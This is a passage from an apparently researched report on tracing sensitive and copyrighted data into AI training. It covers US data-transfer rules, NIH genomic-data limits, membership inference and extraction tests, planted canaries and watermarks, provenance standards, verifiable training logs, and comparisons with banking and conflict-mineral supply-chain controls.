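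Private plaintiffs have moved faster, using an older law, the federal Wiretap Act. It lets a company intercept a communication if one party to it, such as a website, consents, unless the company's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Plaintiffs argue that breaking the Justice Department's rule falls under that exception. Hunton's *Plaintiffs Allege Violation of Bulk Data Transfer Rule in Class Actions* describes what appear to be the first such suits, against the advertising companies Index Exchange and Xandr, a Microsoft subsidiary.

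On 16 June 2026, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the case against Index Exchange, holding that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a breach of the rule, according to Haynes Boone's *Federal Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Amid Alleged DOJ Bulk Data*. Similar suits are pending. Epstein Becker Green's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* describes one in which the plaintiff alleges that Lenovo's American website sent identifiers from more than 100,000 people to its Chinese parent.

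If the theory holds up in court, people will be able to sue over a breach that otherwise only the government can punish. Such suits will probably work best against website trackers, because anyone with the right software can see where a browser sends data. A broker that emails a file to a buyer abroad leaves no such trace. California's broker registry, which records some foreign sales, may help investigators find a few of these transfers.

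### Genetic data from the National Institutes of Health

NIH lets researchers use genetic data from many thousands of study participants only under *controlled access*. A researcher applies for a dataset, states the intended use and names the people who will use it. The researcher's university signs an agreement, and an NIH committee decides whether to grant access. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data*, users may share the data, or anything derived from it, only with people or organisations named in the request.

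In March 2025, NIH applied these terms to generative AI. Researchers may not put the data into public AI tools, and NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) also forbids them to share generative models trained on the data, or those models' parameters (the numbers set during training). *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice to staff at Washington University in St. Louis, adds that researchers need NIH's approval even to train such a model. They can still publish their scientific findings.

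The ban exists because a generative model might reproduce parts of its training data. The Justice Department considers whether a particular model can do this, whereas NIH restricts all generative models trained on the data. NIH's approach is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that a model leaks, but it also stops researchers from sharing models that leak nothing. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked scientists how to limit leaks while still allowing innovation.

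NIH relies heavily on universities to police access. Since January 2025, universities have had to attest that the computer systems holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171, a much stricter federal security standard. COGR, an association of research universities, has warned about the cost. NIH can withdraw access from researchers who break the terms, a serious threat to those whose work depends on the data.

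In December 2025, NIH proposed a single policy for all controlled-access data. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft covers several of the Justice Department's categories, along with health and financial data, images of the face or head, and individual results from clinical trials. Institutions could share such data openly only if participants' consent allowed it and the risk was very low, or if the law required it. The American Medical Informatics Association objects to classifying data by type alone, because the chance of identifying someone also depends on the user's tools and what other data they can link to it.

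### Graded access to data about dangerous viruses

The Justice Department's definition of human 'omic data excludes pathogen data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting some pathogen data because a model trained on it might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Its five "Biosecurity Data Levels" would have increasingly strict access rules.

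| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Most biological data, which stays open |
| BDL-1 | General features of viruses |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of animal viruses, such as the ability to jump between species |
| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread |
| BDL-4 | Changes that could make human viruses more dangerous |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the framework to the way institutions handle sensitive health records, and reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. The *Science* article describes their endorsement as a broader plea, made after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to set rules for genetic engineering. Their support for restricting hazardous data is therefore clearer than their support for the framework's five levels.

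The main objection is that the same data helps people fight disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally sympathetic post by a University of Virginia researcher, points out that the system might have restricted much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus. Scientists were measuring how spike protein mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. These measurements could help a model design a worse variant, but vaccine developers needed them quickly. Any workable version of the system would need to give many laboratories access within days of an outbreak.

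A second difficulty is that much of this data is already public, and a new access rule cannot recall copies that laboratories and AI developers have downloaded. The proposal would work best for data that scientists have yet to produce. Political support is also uncertain, since the Trump administration wants fast AI development and has launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

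### What known recipients make possible

Unlike most of the data owners in earlier cases, NIH knows who has its data because it keeps a list of approved users, who have all accepted its terms. Reddit had to plant a post to learn that its text had reached Perplexity. If a model reproduces records from a controlled dataset, investigators can start with NIH's list, but they would have little idea where to start if hundreds of brokers sold the data. The proposed levels for virus data could work the same way if few people received the most dangerous files.

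The Justice Department has no such list. Thousands of companies may lawfully hold Americans' location or health data, and a buyer can hide its ownership behind a company in another country. The department relies instead on a duty that applies to every American seller and on the threat of prison. This threat should deter sellers more than California's daily fines for false registrations, but only if they think the department might catch them.

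Some of the burden falls on researchers. The Justice Department declined to create a general exemption for genetic research, so an American scientist who accepts a grant from a Chinese university in return for bulk genetic data breaks the rule. Federally funded projects are exempt, co-authors may share data if no money or other benefit changes hands, and others can apply for a licence. The NIH security standard may be harder for small universities to meet than for rich ones, which can spread the cost over many projects.

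### A second buyer the seller cannot see

The Justice Department's rule is weakest when data is resold twice abroad. Suppose an American DNA-testing company sells the genomes of 5,000 customers to a Belgian laboratory. As the rule requires, the contract forbids the laboratory to resell them to a country of concern or a covered person. The laboratory then sells them to an AI company in Singapore that has no Chinese owners. This doesn't break the contract, because Singapore is not a country of concern. The Singaporean company then sells the genomes to a developer in Shanghai.

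The Singaporean company never agreed to the American seller's terms, and the rule does not require the Belgian laboratory to impose them on its own buyers. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics has such a requirement for raw location data. The Justice Department's sample clause goes a little further than the rule by making the licence non-transferable and forbidding the buyer to let others resell the data to covered persons. But sellers do not have to use that wording, and a Belgian laboratory that breaks the clause has little reason to tell anyone.

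The American company has to report only breaches that it knows of or suspects, and it may never hear of the Singaporean company. The department's guide says that a seller that did adequate checks generally has not broken the rule if a buyer breaks its promise or if the seller fails to notice the breach. That would apply even if the Belgian laboratory had sold directly to Shanghai. This standard is fair to honest sellers, who cannot supervise companies abroad, but it also means that the data can reach a forbidden developer without any American company breaking the law.

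The department could pursue the foreign companies if they had conspired to evade the rule, though it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American business. It could also designate the Singaporean company a covered person, which would cut off future sales from the United States. Neither step would retrieve the genomes or affect a model that the Shanghai developer had already trained on them.

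Gravy must plant traceable records in each buyer's copy, but they would help only if the seller could find them later, which is hard to do in a private training set.

NIH has a similar problem with models. If a student uploads a forbidden model to Hugging Face and labels it with a permissive license, someone who downloads it may not know where it came from. NIH can end the student's access and pressure the university, but its agreement does not bind the downloader.

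## Testing a finished model for restricted data

An NIH official who found the student's model on Hugging Face could try to infer its training data from its behaviour. Authors, publishers and regulators often face the same task, because developers keep their training data secret and intermediaries have little reason to reveal their sales. Anyone investigating a model can compare how well it predicts the text in question with how well it predicts similar text, try to make it reproduce the text, or look for a mark planted in the text before anyone copied it. These methods can sometimes prove that a developer used a text, but they rarely show how the developer got it.

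### How a membership test works

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Training raises the probabilities of the words that actually come next in the training texts, so the model usually predicts those texts a little better than comparable texts it was not trained on. *Membership inference* uses this difference to guess whether a particular text was in the training data.

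Membership inference began as a privacy attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on classifiers they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data can reveal that they were ill.

A tester runs the text through the model and averages how well the model predicted each word. This score means little alone, because any model predicts a cliché easily and a list of chemical names badly, whatever its developer trained it on. The tester therefore needs a comparison set of texts of the same kind and difficulty that the developer did not train on. The tester then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

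The *true positive rate* is the share of used texts that the test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of unused texts that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

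### Why most flagged documents can be innocent

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 documents against a model whose developer used 100 of them in training. The test catches 20% of used documents and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it correctly flags 20 documents and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. If the publisher complained about all 119, only 20 of the complaints, or about 17%, would be correct.

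Flags from the same test are much more reliable if the developer used half of the documents. In that case 1,000 flags are right and 50 are wrong, so 95% are correct. A flag is persuasive only when there is already good reason to suspect the developer, such as a known download of the collection that contains the document, and a publisher who can prove the download hardly needs the test.

### The false positive rate nobody can measure

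The publisher in this example knew the test's false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model. The rate is how often the test would accuse the developer if the developer had trained the same model without the document. To measure it, the publisher would have to train such models, which would take the developer's full dataset and methods, and an enormous budget. Researchers therefore estimate the rate in other ways, and the paper finds a flaw in each.

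The most common substitute is text published after the developer finished collecting data, but newer text also differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions. One widely used benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles written after 1 January 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a simple program that counted words, without consulting a model, caught 94.7% of the older articles with a false positive rate of 5%, easily beating the best membership test on that benchmark. A high score there may therefore only show that a test can tell old articles from new ones.

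Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but it works only for texts written within a few weeks of that date. The developer may also have collected that source years before the cutoff, and then none of the test texts were in the training data.

An author could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published work and to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model whose developer had removed her books from the training data would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it had learned the name from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. Publishing a work changes what other people write, so the higher probability may come from training on their writing rather than on the work itself.

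*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that membership inference tests often flag data that a model was not trained on but that closely resembles its training data. In the paper's example, an auditor presents such a test to a judge, and the accused company discredits it by showing that it also flags similar data the company never used.

Civil courts do not require certainty, so an imperfect test could still be useful evidence. But a judge needs to know how often the test is wrong to decide how much weight to give it.

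### What the strongest tests achieve

Researchers can measure these tests' error rates on open models, whose training data is public. Wang and colleagues used models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts used before and after that point were otherwise alike. Six published tests did no better than chance, within statistical error, at telling the two sets of texts apart on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

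Those tests examine only the suspect model. A stronger kind also uses *reference models*, some trained with the document and some without, to measure how much difference it makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and a billion parameters. The test beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models saw each text once, as is usual in training. Showing a small model half as much data, with each text seen twice, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. No author could afford to run this test on a commercial model.

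*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) ran the test under nearly ideal conditions. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the data and training order for its model OLMo 2 1B. The researchers re-ran a stage of its training that covered 50 billion tokens. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the training data. The institute's original model served as the reference, since its training data was otherwise the same.

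On average, the inserted document became easier for the model to predict than its partner, and this held in 85.4% of pairs. The effect was too uneven to identify individual documents. With a 1% false positive rate, the basic test caught 3.8% of the documents inserted once, and a better scoring method caught 8.8%. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99 in every 100 of the basic test's flags would have been wrong. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

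Whole collections are much easier to test, because the unevenness averages out. With the ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the use of a collection at the usual 5% significance level. When the reference was an earlier published version of the same model, which an outsider could easily get, the test needed 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore better able to detect the use of its work than the author of one essay.

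A collection test still fails if the comparison set is wrong. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 scientific papers that they had left out of training, using StackExchange posts as the comparison set. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because training on other scientific papers had made the model better at predicting papers in general.

### Repeated text is easier to detect

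Most of these experiments used each document once. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model and randomly varied the number of copies. The table gives the best AUC among four tests for passages from little-read books.

| Copies in the training data | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
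| 256 | 1.000 |

Banaei and colleagues saw the same pattern with scientific papers. Their test detected about 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though most of these repetition levels had only about 100 pairs.

Wei and colleagues found that a developer could weaken the traces in two ways without removing the text. The same number of copies left a fainter trace in a larger training set, and passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace by the end. Later training to make a model a useful assistant weakens the traces less, and in the OLMo experiment 89% of the average effect survived it.

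Repeated texts are easier to detect, which favours famous works because many websites quote them and many pirates copy them. Repetition can also expose resale by intermediaries, since a text that several of them have sold may reach the developer several times. An obscure author whose essay passed through one broker has the least chance of detecting its use in training.

### Making the model reproduce the text

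If a model writes out a long passage of a book, the developer almost certainly trained on that passage. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a coincidence as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried divided by the number of equally plausible ways the text could have continued. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion plausible continuations, the chance is about one in a billion. The tester also has to keep the passage out of the prompt, since a chatbot can repeat text it has just received.

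Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The Claude and GPT results are described earlier. They also recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without bypassing either model's safeguards. Most of their attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, even though they had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised.

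*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests of 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few of the books, including *1984*, almost entirely. A model may memorise one plaintiff's book and little of another's, even if the developer trained on both. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the book.

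Short matches are weak evidence too. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the test of commercial models, criticises another study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. That study counted any run of five matching words, while researchers in the field usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so the models could have rebuilt short phrases from the names and events in them. In 24 of its 243 tests, the study reported recovering 20–51% of a book even though no answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was meant to match.

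Most importantly, the study did not test the models on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorisation. Cooper published the criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in copyright lawsuits. The criticism does not show that the models hadn't memorised the books, and Cooper thinks they may well have memorised a great deal.

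### Planting a random mark

Zhang and colleagues address the unknown false positive rate by choosing the comparison set before the data is published. A newspaper, for example, lists 1,000 meaningless strings, picks one at random with equal probability, and hides it in the code of an article's web page. Later it ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them. If the developer never trained on the article, the ranking doesn't depend on which string the newspaper picked, so that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

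More generally, if the newspaper counts a rank in the top *k* of *N* strings as a positive result, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or train its own model. Researchers call a planted string a *canary*. Planted passages are also called *copyright traps*, like the invented streets that some mapmakers add to catch copyists.

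The calculation holds only if the draw was random and the string is meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. Before publication, the newspaper should also give the list and the result of the draw to someone independent. Otherwise, it could test the model first and then pick the string that ranked highest. It must also report any marks that fail the test, because if it plants 50 marks and the developer used none of them, there is still about a 5% chance that at least one will rank first.

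A random string that appears once will often go undetected, like any other text that appears once. Other methods spread the mark over more text. A *watermark* slightly favours certain words, chosen with a secret key, throughout a document. A model trained on enough of this text favours the same words, which a statistical test can detect. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a dataset to add a watermark, then examines only the suspect model's answers. It worked on four datasets and three families of models, even when only about half of the data carried the mark, but was weaker when the model's answers were short or predictable. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a mathematical limit on the false positive rate.

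Both methods address fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Marked text can make up a large share of that dataset, whereas a single publisher's text would be a tiny part of the data used to train a large model from scratch.

Invented facts can also serve as marks. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting passages with made-up details about something that doesn't exist. The owner can later ask the model about it through an ordinary commercial service, whereas ranking random strings requires the model's word probabilities, which such services often withhold. But the owner has to publish falsehoods, which a novelist could do more easily than a medical publisher. Planted marks also don't help with books that were pirated before the marks were added.

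### Deduplication, rewriting and conversion

Data often changes on its way from the owner to the model. Developers and dataset compilers commonly remove repeated passages, which leaves fewer copies to detect and can push a text back to the top row of the table. This cleaning targets text such as a mark repeated word for word across a thousand pages. Giving each page a different string avoids the filter but leaves only one copy of each string. Invented facts survive more easily because each page can phrase them differently.

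Rewriting the text weakens membership tests more. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) used AI models to paraphrase texts while keeping their meaning, then fine-tuned other models on the paraphrases. Nine membership tests that had detected training on the original wording became much less reliable, although some signal remained. A broker could cheaply do the same before resale, to hide the source or improve the text.

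An ordinary file conversion can weaken the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues trained on scientific papers taken from their source files and then tested with the text of the PDF versions, the effect was only about 35% as large, though their estimate is rough. An owner who tests with the original file may miss a copy that an intermediary has converted.

Marks that do not depend on exact wording survive paraphrasing better. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 for planted text that steers the model towards particular topics, even after full paraphrasing. Wei and colleagues could also still extract personal details from models trained on paraphrased biographies. Paraphrasing may therefore hide the copying of an article without making a person's address any harder to extract.

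### Proving use without proving the route

Suppose the newspaper's marks rank first in test after test, so the developer has trained on its articles. The developer may have crawled the site, downloaded the articles from Common Crawl, or bought them from an aggregator with a valid licence or from a reseller that had dropped a ban on AI training. If the words are the same in each case, the model will be too. It may even have learned them from another model's outputs. The tests can't show which source the words came from, and Shen and colleagues described the same limit for consent.

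How much a test for training data matters depends on the legal claim. In an American copyright case, a developer that says it had a licence generally has to prove it, so evidence of use can force it to explain where it got the text. A contract claim also needs proof that the developer agreed to the contract, and a section 1201 claim needs proof of who bypassed the technical protection. In *Bartz*, a perfect membership test would have proved the training, which Judge Alsup held lawful, but not the downloads.

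An owner can learn something about the route by controlling who gets which mark. If the newspaper gives each licensee a differently marked copy, the mark in the model points to one licensee. *Leave No TRACE* reports that its test can distinguish datasets marked with different keys. The FTC's order requires Gravy to plant records in its data for a similar purpose. Reddit's test post identified part of the route because only Google's crawler could reach the post.

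These marks identify only the copy. A licensee's mark in a model does not show whether the licensee sold the data, gave it away or lost it to hackers, as Gravy did. It also does not identify any resellers who handled the file afterwards. The method does not work if the owner has sold identical copies to everyone.

### How courts have used evidence from models

US federal judges admit expert evidence only if they find the method reliable, and one factor they consider is whether it has a known error rate. Zhang and colleagues' objection to membership tests is therefore a legal problem as well as a statistical one. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling in *Bartz* relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, without technical analysis of its models.

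Courts have paid more attention to extraction, because it can show both that a developer used a work and that the model outputs copies of it. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both remarked on the lack of evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books. In the Munich case over song lyrics, simple prompts produced the lyrics, and the court treated both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model as copies. In other cases, authors have relied on ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. This is much weaker evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia.

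Tests on models are probably most useful at the start of an American lawsuit. A complaint only has to make its claim plausible, so a long extracted passage or a top-ranked mark may get the case to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The developer's purchase records, and any logs it kept, may then show where the data came from. In many other countries, parties get far fewer of each other's documents, so an owner there depends more on the tests.

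A model may not stay available for long. Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2025, and by 29 November Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in the Claude app. A data owner who learns of a resale several years later may find that the model is no longer public, and would then need a court order to test any copy the developer had kept.

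## Provenance records and verifiable training logs

Tests on a finished model can show that a developer used a text, but rarely who sold it or on what terms. Provenance records and training logs could supply that information. A provenance record travels with the data and lists its origin and conditions. The developer makes a training log during training, and an outsider can use it to check what data went into the model.

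### What a provenance record lists

The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight fields for every dataset, plus a unique ID. According to the privacy association IAPP, 19 large companies were behind the proposal, including IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen. The table shows what an accurate record might contain for the picture Ana uploaded to a photo site.

| Field | What it covers | Honest entry for Ana's picture |
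|---|---|---|
| Source | Who created the data | A member of the photo site |
| Lineage | Earlier datasets it came from | The site's bundle, then the aggregator's |
| Legal rights | Copyright and licences | Ana's copyright, with a non-exclusive licence to the site |
| Privacy and protection | Personal data and safeguards | Shows an identifiable man |
| Generation date | When someone made the data | The day Ana took the picture |
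| Data type | Kind of data | Image with caption |
| Generation method | How someone made it | Photograph; the labelling firm wrote the caption |
| Intended use and restrictions | Permitted and forbidden uses | Supply to business customers; no AI training |

The marketing-data group CDP Institute says the record must identify the legal entity that created the data, even if a different organisation issues the dataset. A labelling firm that issues a dataset therefore could not list itself in place of the data's creator.

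The Alliance released version 1.0.0 after testing it with more than 50 organisations, CMS Critic reported. IBM tried the fields in its process for approving datasets, hoping to clear requests faster. The standards body OASIS is now developing the fields into a general standard, with tags for individual columns of a table. It reports that Hugging Face's model pages have adopted the framework. Lisa Bobbit of Cisco, who co-chairs the OASIS committee, argues in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that companies cannot use AI responsibly unless they know who is responsible for their data and what has happened to it.

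Software companies keep machine-readable lists of the components in their programs to find faulty or badly licensed parts. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. An SPDX list can link a model to its datasets, while CycloneDX lists the model as a component with its own origin and licence duties. Tools such as ModelGo follow these links and flag licences that conflict. Jewitt and colleagues object that the formats and tools assume the licence information exists and is reliable, which is often untrue of datasets.

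Content credentials do a similar job for single files. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera or editing program attaches a record of who made a picture and how they edited it, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. The record includes a *hash* of the picture, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Creators can also state whether they allow AI training.

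### Dropped and false records

A signature reveals tampering, but it cannot stop anyone from removing the whole record. If the aggregator saves Ana's picture in a new format without its credentials, it looks like the billions of pictures that never had any. Ordinary processing often removes the record too, for example when a program extracts text from a web page or shrinks an image. A missing record will be grounds for suspicion only when most lawful data has one and buyers refuse data without one.

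An intermediary can also sign a false record. For example, the aggregator could issue a new record for its mixed bundle and write "none" under restrictions. The signature would help in a lawsuit because it proves that the aggregator made the statement, and the aggregator could hardly blame a clerical slip. But the developer cannot tell from the record alone that the statement is false.

The unique IDs partly solve this problem. If the photo site kept its original record in a public register, and the aggregator's record cited that record's ID, anyone could compare the two. But an aggregator that lies about restrictions can also leave out the ID.

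### How a proof of training data works

A training log starts with the developer, at the other end of the chain. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as a procedure a developer uses to convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular model.

1. The developer settles on its dataset and computes a hash of every item. It combines these hashes, plus a random number of its choice, into a single hash for the whole dataset.
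2. That hash becomes the seed for a random number generator, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data.
3. The developer trains as usual and saves copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*. In the main experiment, which used a 124-million-parameter model, it saved one every 1,000 steps out of 18,000.
4. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training settings and the checkpoints.
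5. The auditor recomputes the seed and tests a sample of the data against the checkpoints. A model briefly predicts text it has just trained on unusually well, so each checkpoint should show the strongest traces of the data from the interval just before it.
6. The auditor retrains the model over a few intervals, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Computer hardware introduces small variations, so the auditor accepts a close match.

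The seed commits the developer to its data before training starts. Otherwise, a developer could later invent an innocent dataset that appeared to lead to the same model. Because the seed depends on the data, changing one item in the declared dataset produces a completely different training order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.

### What the auditor catches

In the experiments, these checks exposed a developer that spliced two training runs together to hide data it had used in the early part of the second run. They also exposed invented checkpoints and a developer that had skipped some of its declared data.

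Undeclared data is harder to catch because the auditor cannot test for text it does not know about. Retraining reveals undeclared data if there is enough of it. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one interval, the retrained checkpoint differed noticeably from the saved one.

The sampling tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, and retraining takes more. Choi and colleagues admit that the method misses small amounts of data added in a few training intervals, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations. One pirated novel among billions of documents would go unnoticed. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the developer does not know that data in advance.

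### Logging every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead of saving occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step, and links to the previous entry, so the developer cannot later edit the log undetected. A program on the developer's machines replays about 1% of the steps to check them. For a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

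A check of 1% of training steps has a 99% chance of missing a single dishonest step. With 100 dishonest steps, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 300 it is about 5%. The method is therefore likely to catch a developer that spreads a pirated library throughout its training, but likely to miss one that adds a few books in one step. The near-certain detection that Liu and Sharma report was for changes spread evenly over the run.

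The log can also help a developer facing a false accusation show that it did *not* use a text. But the fingerprints match exact wording, so a paraphrased copy would count as a different text. The strongest guarantees also require the verifier to have the training data. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the checking program on its own machines, although a large AI lab has the staff to attempt it.

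Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, remove the need to accept a close match when replaying training. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, so two honest runs usually differ slightly. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that keeps the order the same on every chip, so anyone can replay a step of OPEN-1B's training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. One person could not replay the whole run, so many volunteers would each check some steps.

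This precision made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. Gensyn could afford only about a tenth as much training data as a comparable open model had, and OPEN-1B scored lower on benchmarks. Gensyn also published the entire dataset, which developers usually cannot do with a licensed archive.

Other researchers use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to show that a model's training data came from an authorised dataset without disclosing the data or the model. Liu and Sharma consider proofs of the full training process too slow for large models, citing a system that takes just under a second per update for 10 million parameters. *SciCheck* (2026), aimed at scientific research, has developers commit to a checkpoint after each pass through the data.

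### A purchased file that passes every check

Suppose the developer that bought Ana's picture keeps a perfect log of its training on a file of 50,000 captioned pictures from the labelling firm. An auditor replays every step and confirms that the developer used exactly this file and nothing undeclared. The replay can't reveal that the aggregator broke the ban on AI training, or whether the labelling firm had the right to sell all the pictures.

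*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verifying training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and links its proofs to records of the data's origin. *ZKPROV* criticises earlier methods for assuming that all training data is authorised. But its method still needs someone to decide which datasets to authorise, and that person would have to work from the same paperwork as the developer.

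The log would still help Ana. If the auditor let her check her picture against it, she could learn that the developer had used the picture, provided that nobody had resized the file before it reached the developer. That would give her the proof of copying that a copyright claim needs. An investigator would need more records to find out who broke the clause. If each seller had kept a hash of every file it sold together with the contract, the investigator could match the developer's file to the labelling firm's sale and trace the individual pictures back from there.

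A log also covers only one training run. If the developer trains on text written by another model, the log records that text but not the data used to train that model.

### Customer checks in banking

Bank customers may also want to hide where their money came from. American banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. When a company opens its first account, the bank must generally also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and someone who controls it.

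For most transfers of $3,000 or more, each bank in the chain must pass the sender's name, address and account number to the next. This "travel rule" works like a flow-down clause, but it is law, so an intermediary cannot drop the information by using different paperwork. Government examiners inspect banks, and the penalties can be large. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Provenance standards for data have no such legal backing.

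Even anti-money-laundering controls miss most laundered money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized probably around 0.2% of the proceeds of crime laundered through the financial system. One weakness, also found in data sales, is that a bank mainly checks its own customer, who may be acting for someone else.

Data is harder to police than money because no register lists the owner of every photograph and forum post, whereas a bank can check a passport or a company register. A data seller also keeps its copy and can sell it again, whereas a bank can freeze money.

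### What conflict-mineral reports have achieved

Minerals resemble training data more closely, because they pass through many traders and get mixed. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and other products. A 2010 law requires many companies listed in the United States to ask whether the minerals in their products may come from Congo or its neighbours. If they have reason to think so, they must investigate and report the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law does not forbid them to buy the minerals.

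The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a sample of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), its last report under the law, estimates that 63% of companies reached a preliminary view about where their minerals came from. Of the companies that then investigated further, 62% still could not determine whether the minerals came from the region, 33% concluded that they might have, and none could rule it out. In GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the previous year's filings, 53% could not tell, though the margins of error are up to 10 percentage points.

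These companies had a legal duty to ask, a standard method and years of practice. A developer that asked its data suppliers similar questions would probably get many similar answers.

### Smelters as a checkpoint

The main audits take place at smelters and refiners, which are far fewer than the mines or the manufacturers. They are also the last point at which anyone can easily separate ore by source, because melting mixes it. Almost all the companies that investigated used guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that call for independent audits of smelters. 9to5Mac reports that Apple requires every smelter and refiner it identifies in its supply chain to undergo one each year, and takes steps to end business with those that refuse. Apple still cannot always determine the country of origin, because it buys no minerals directly from mines.

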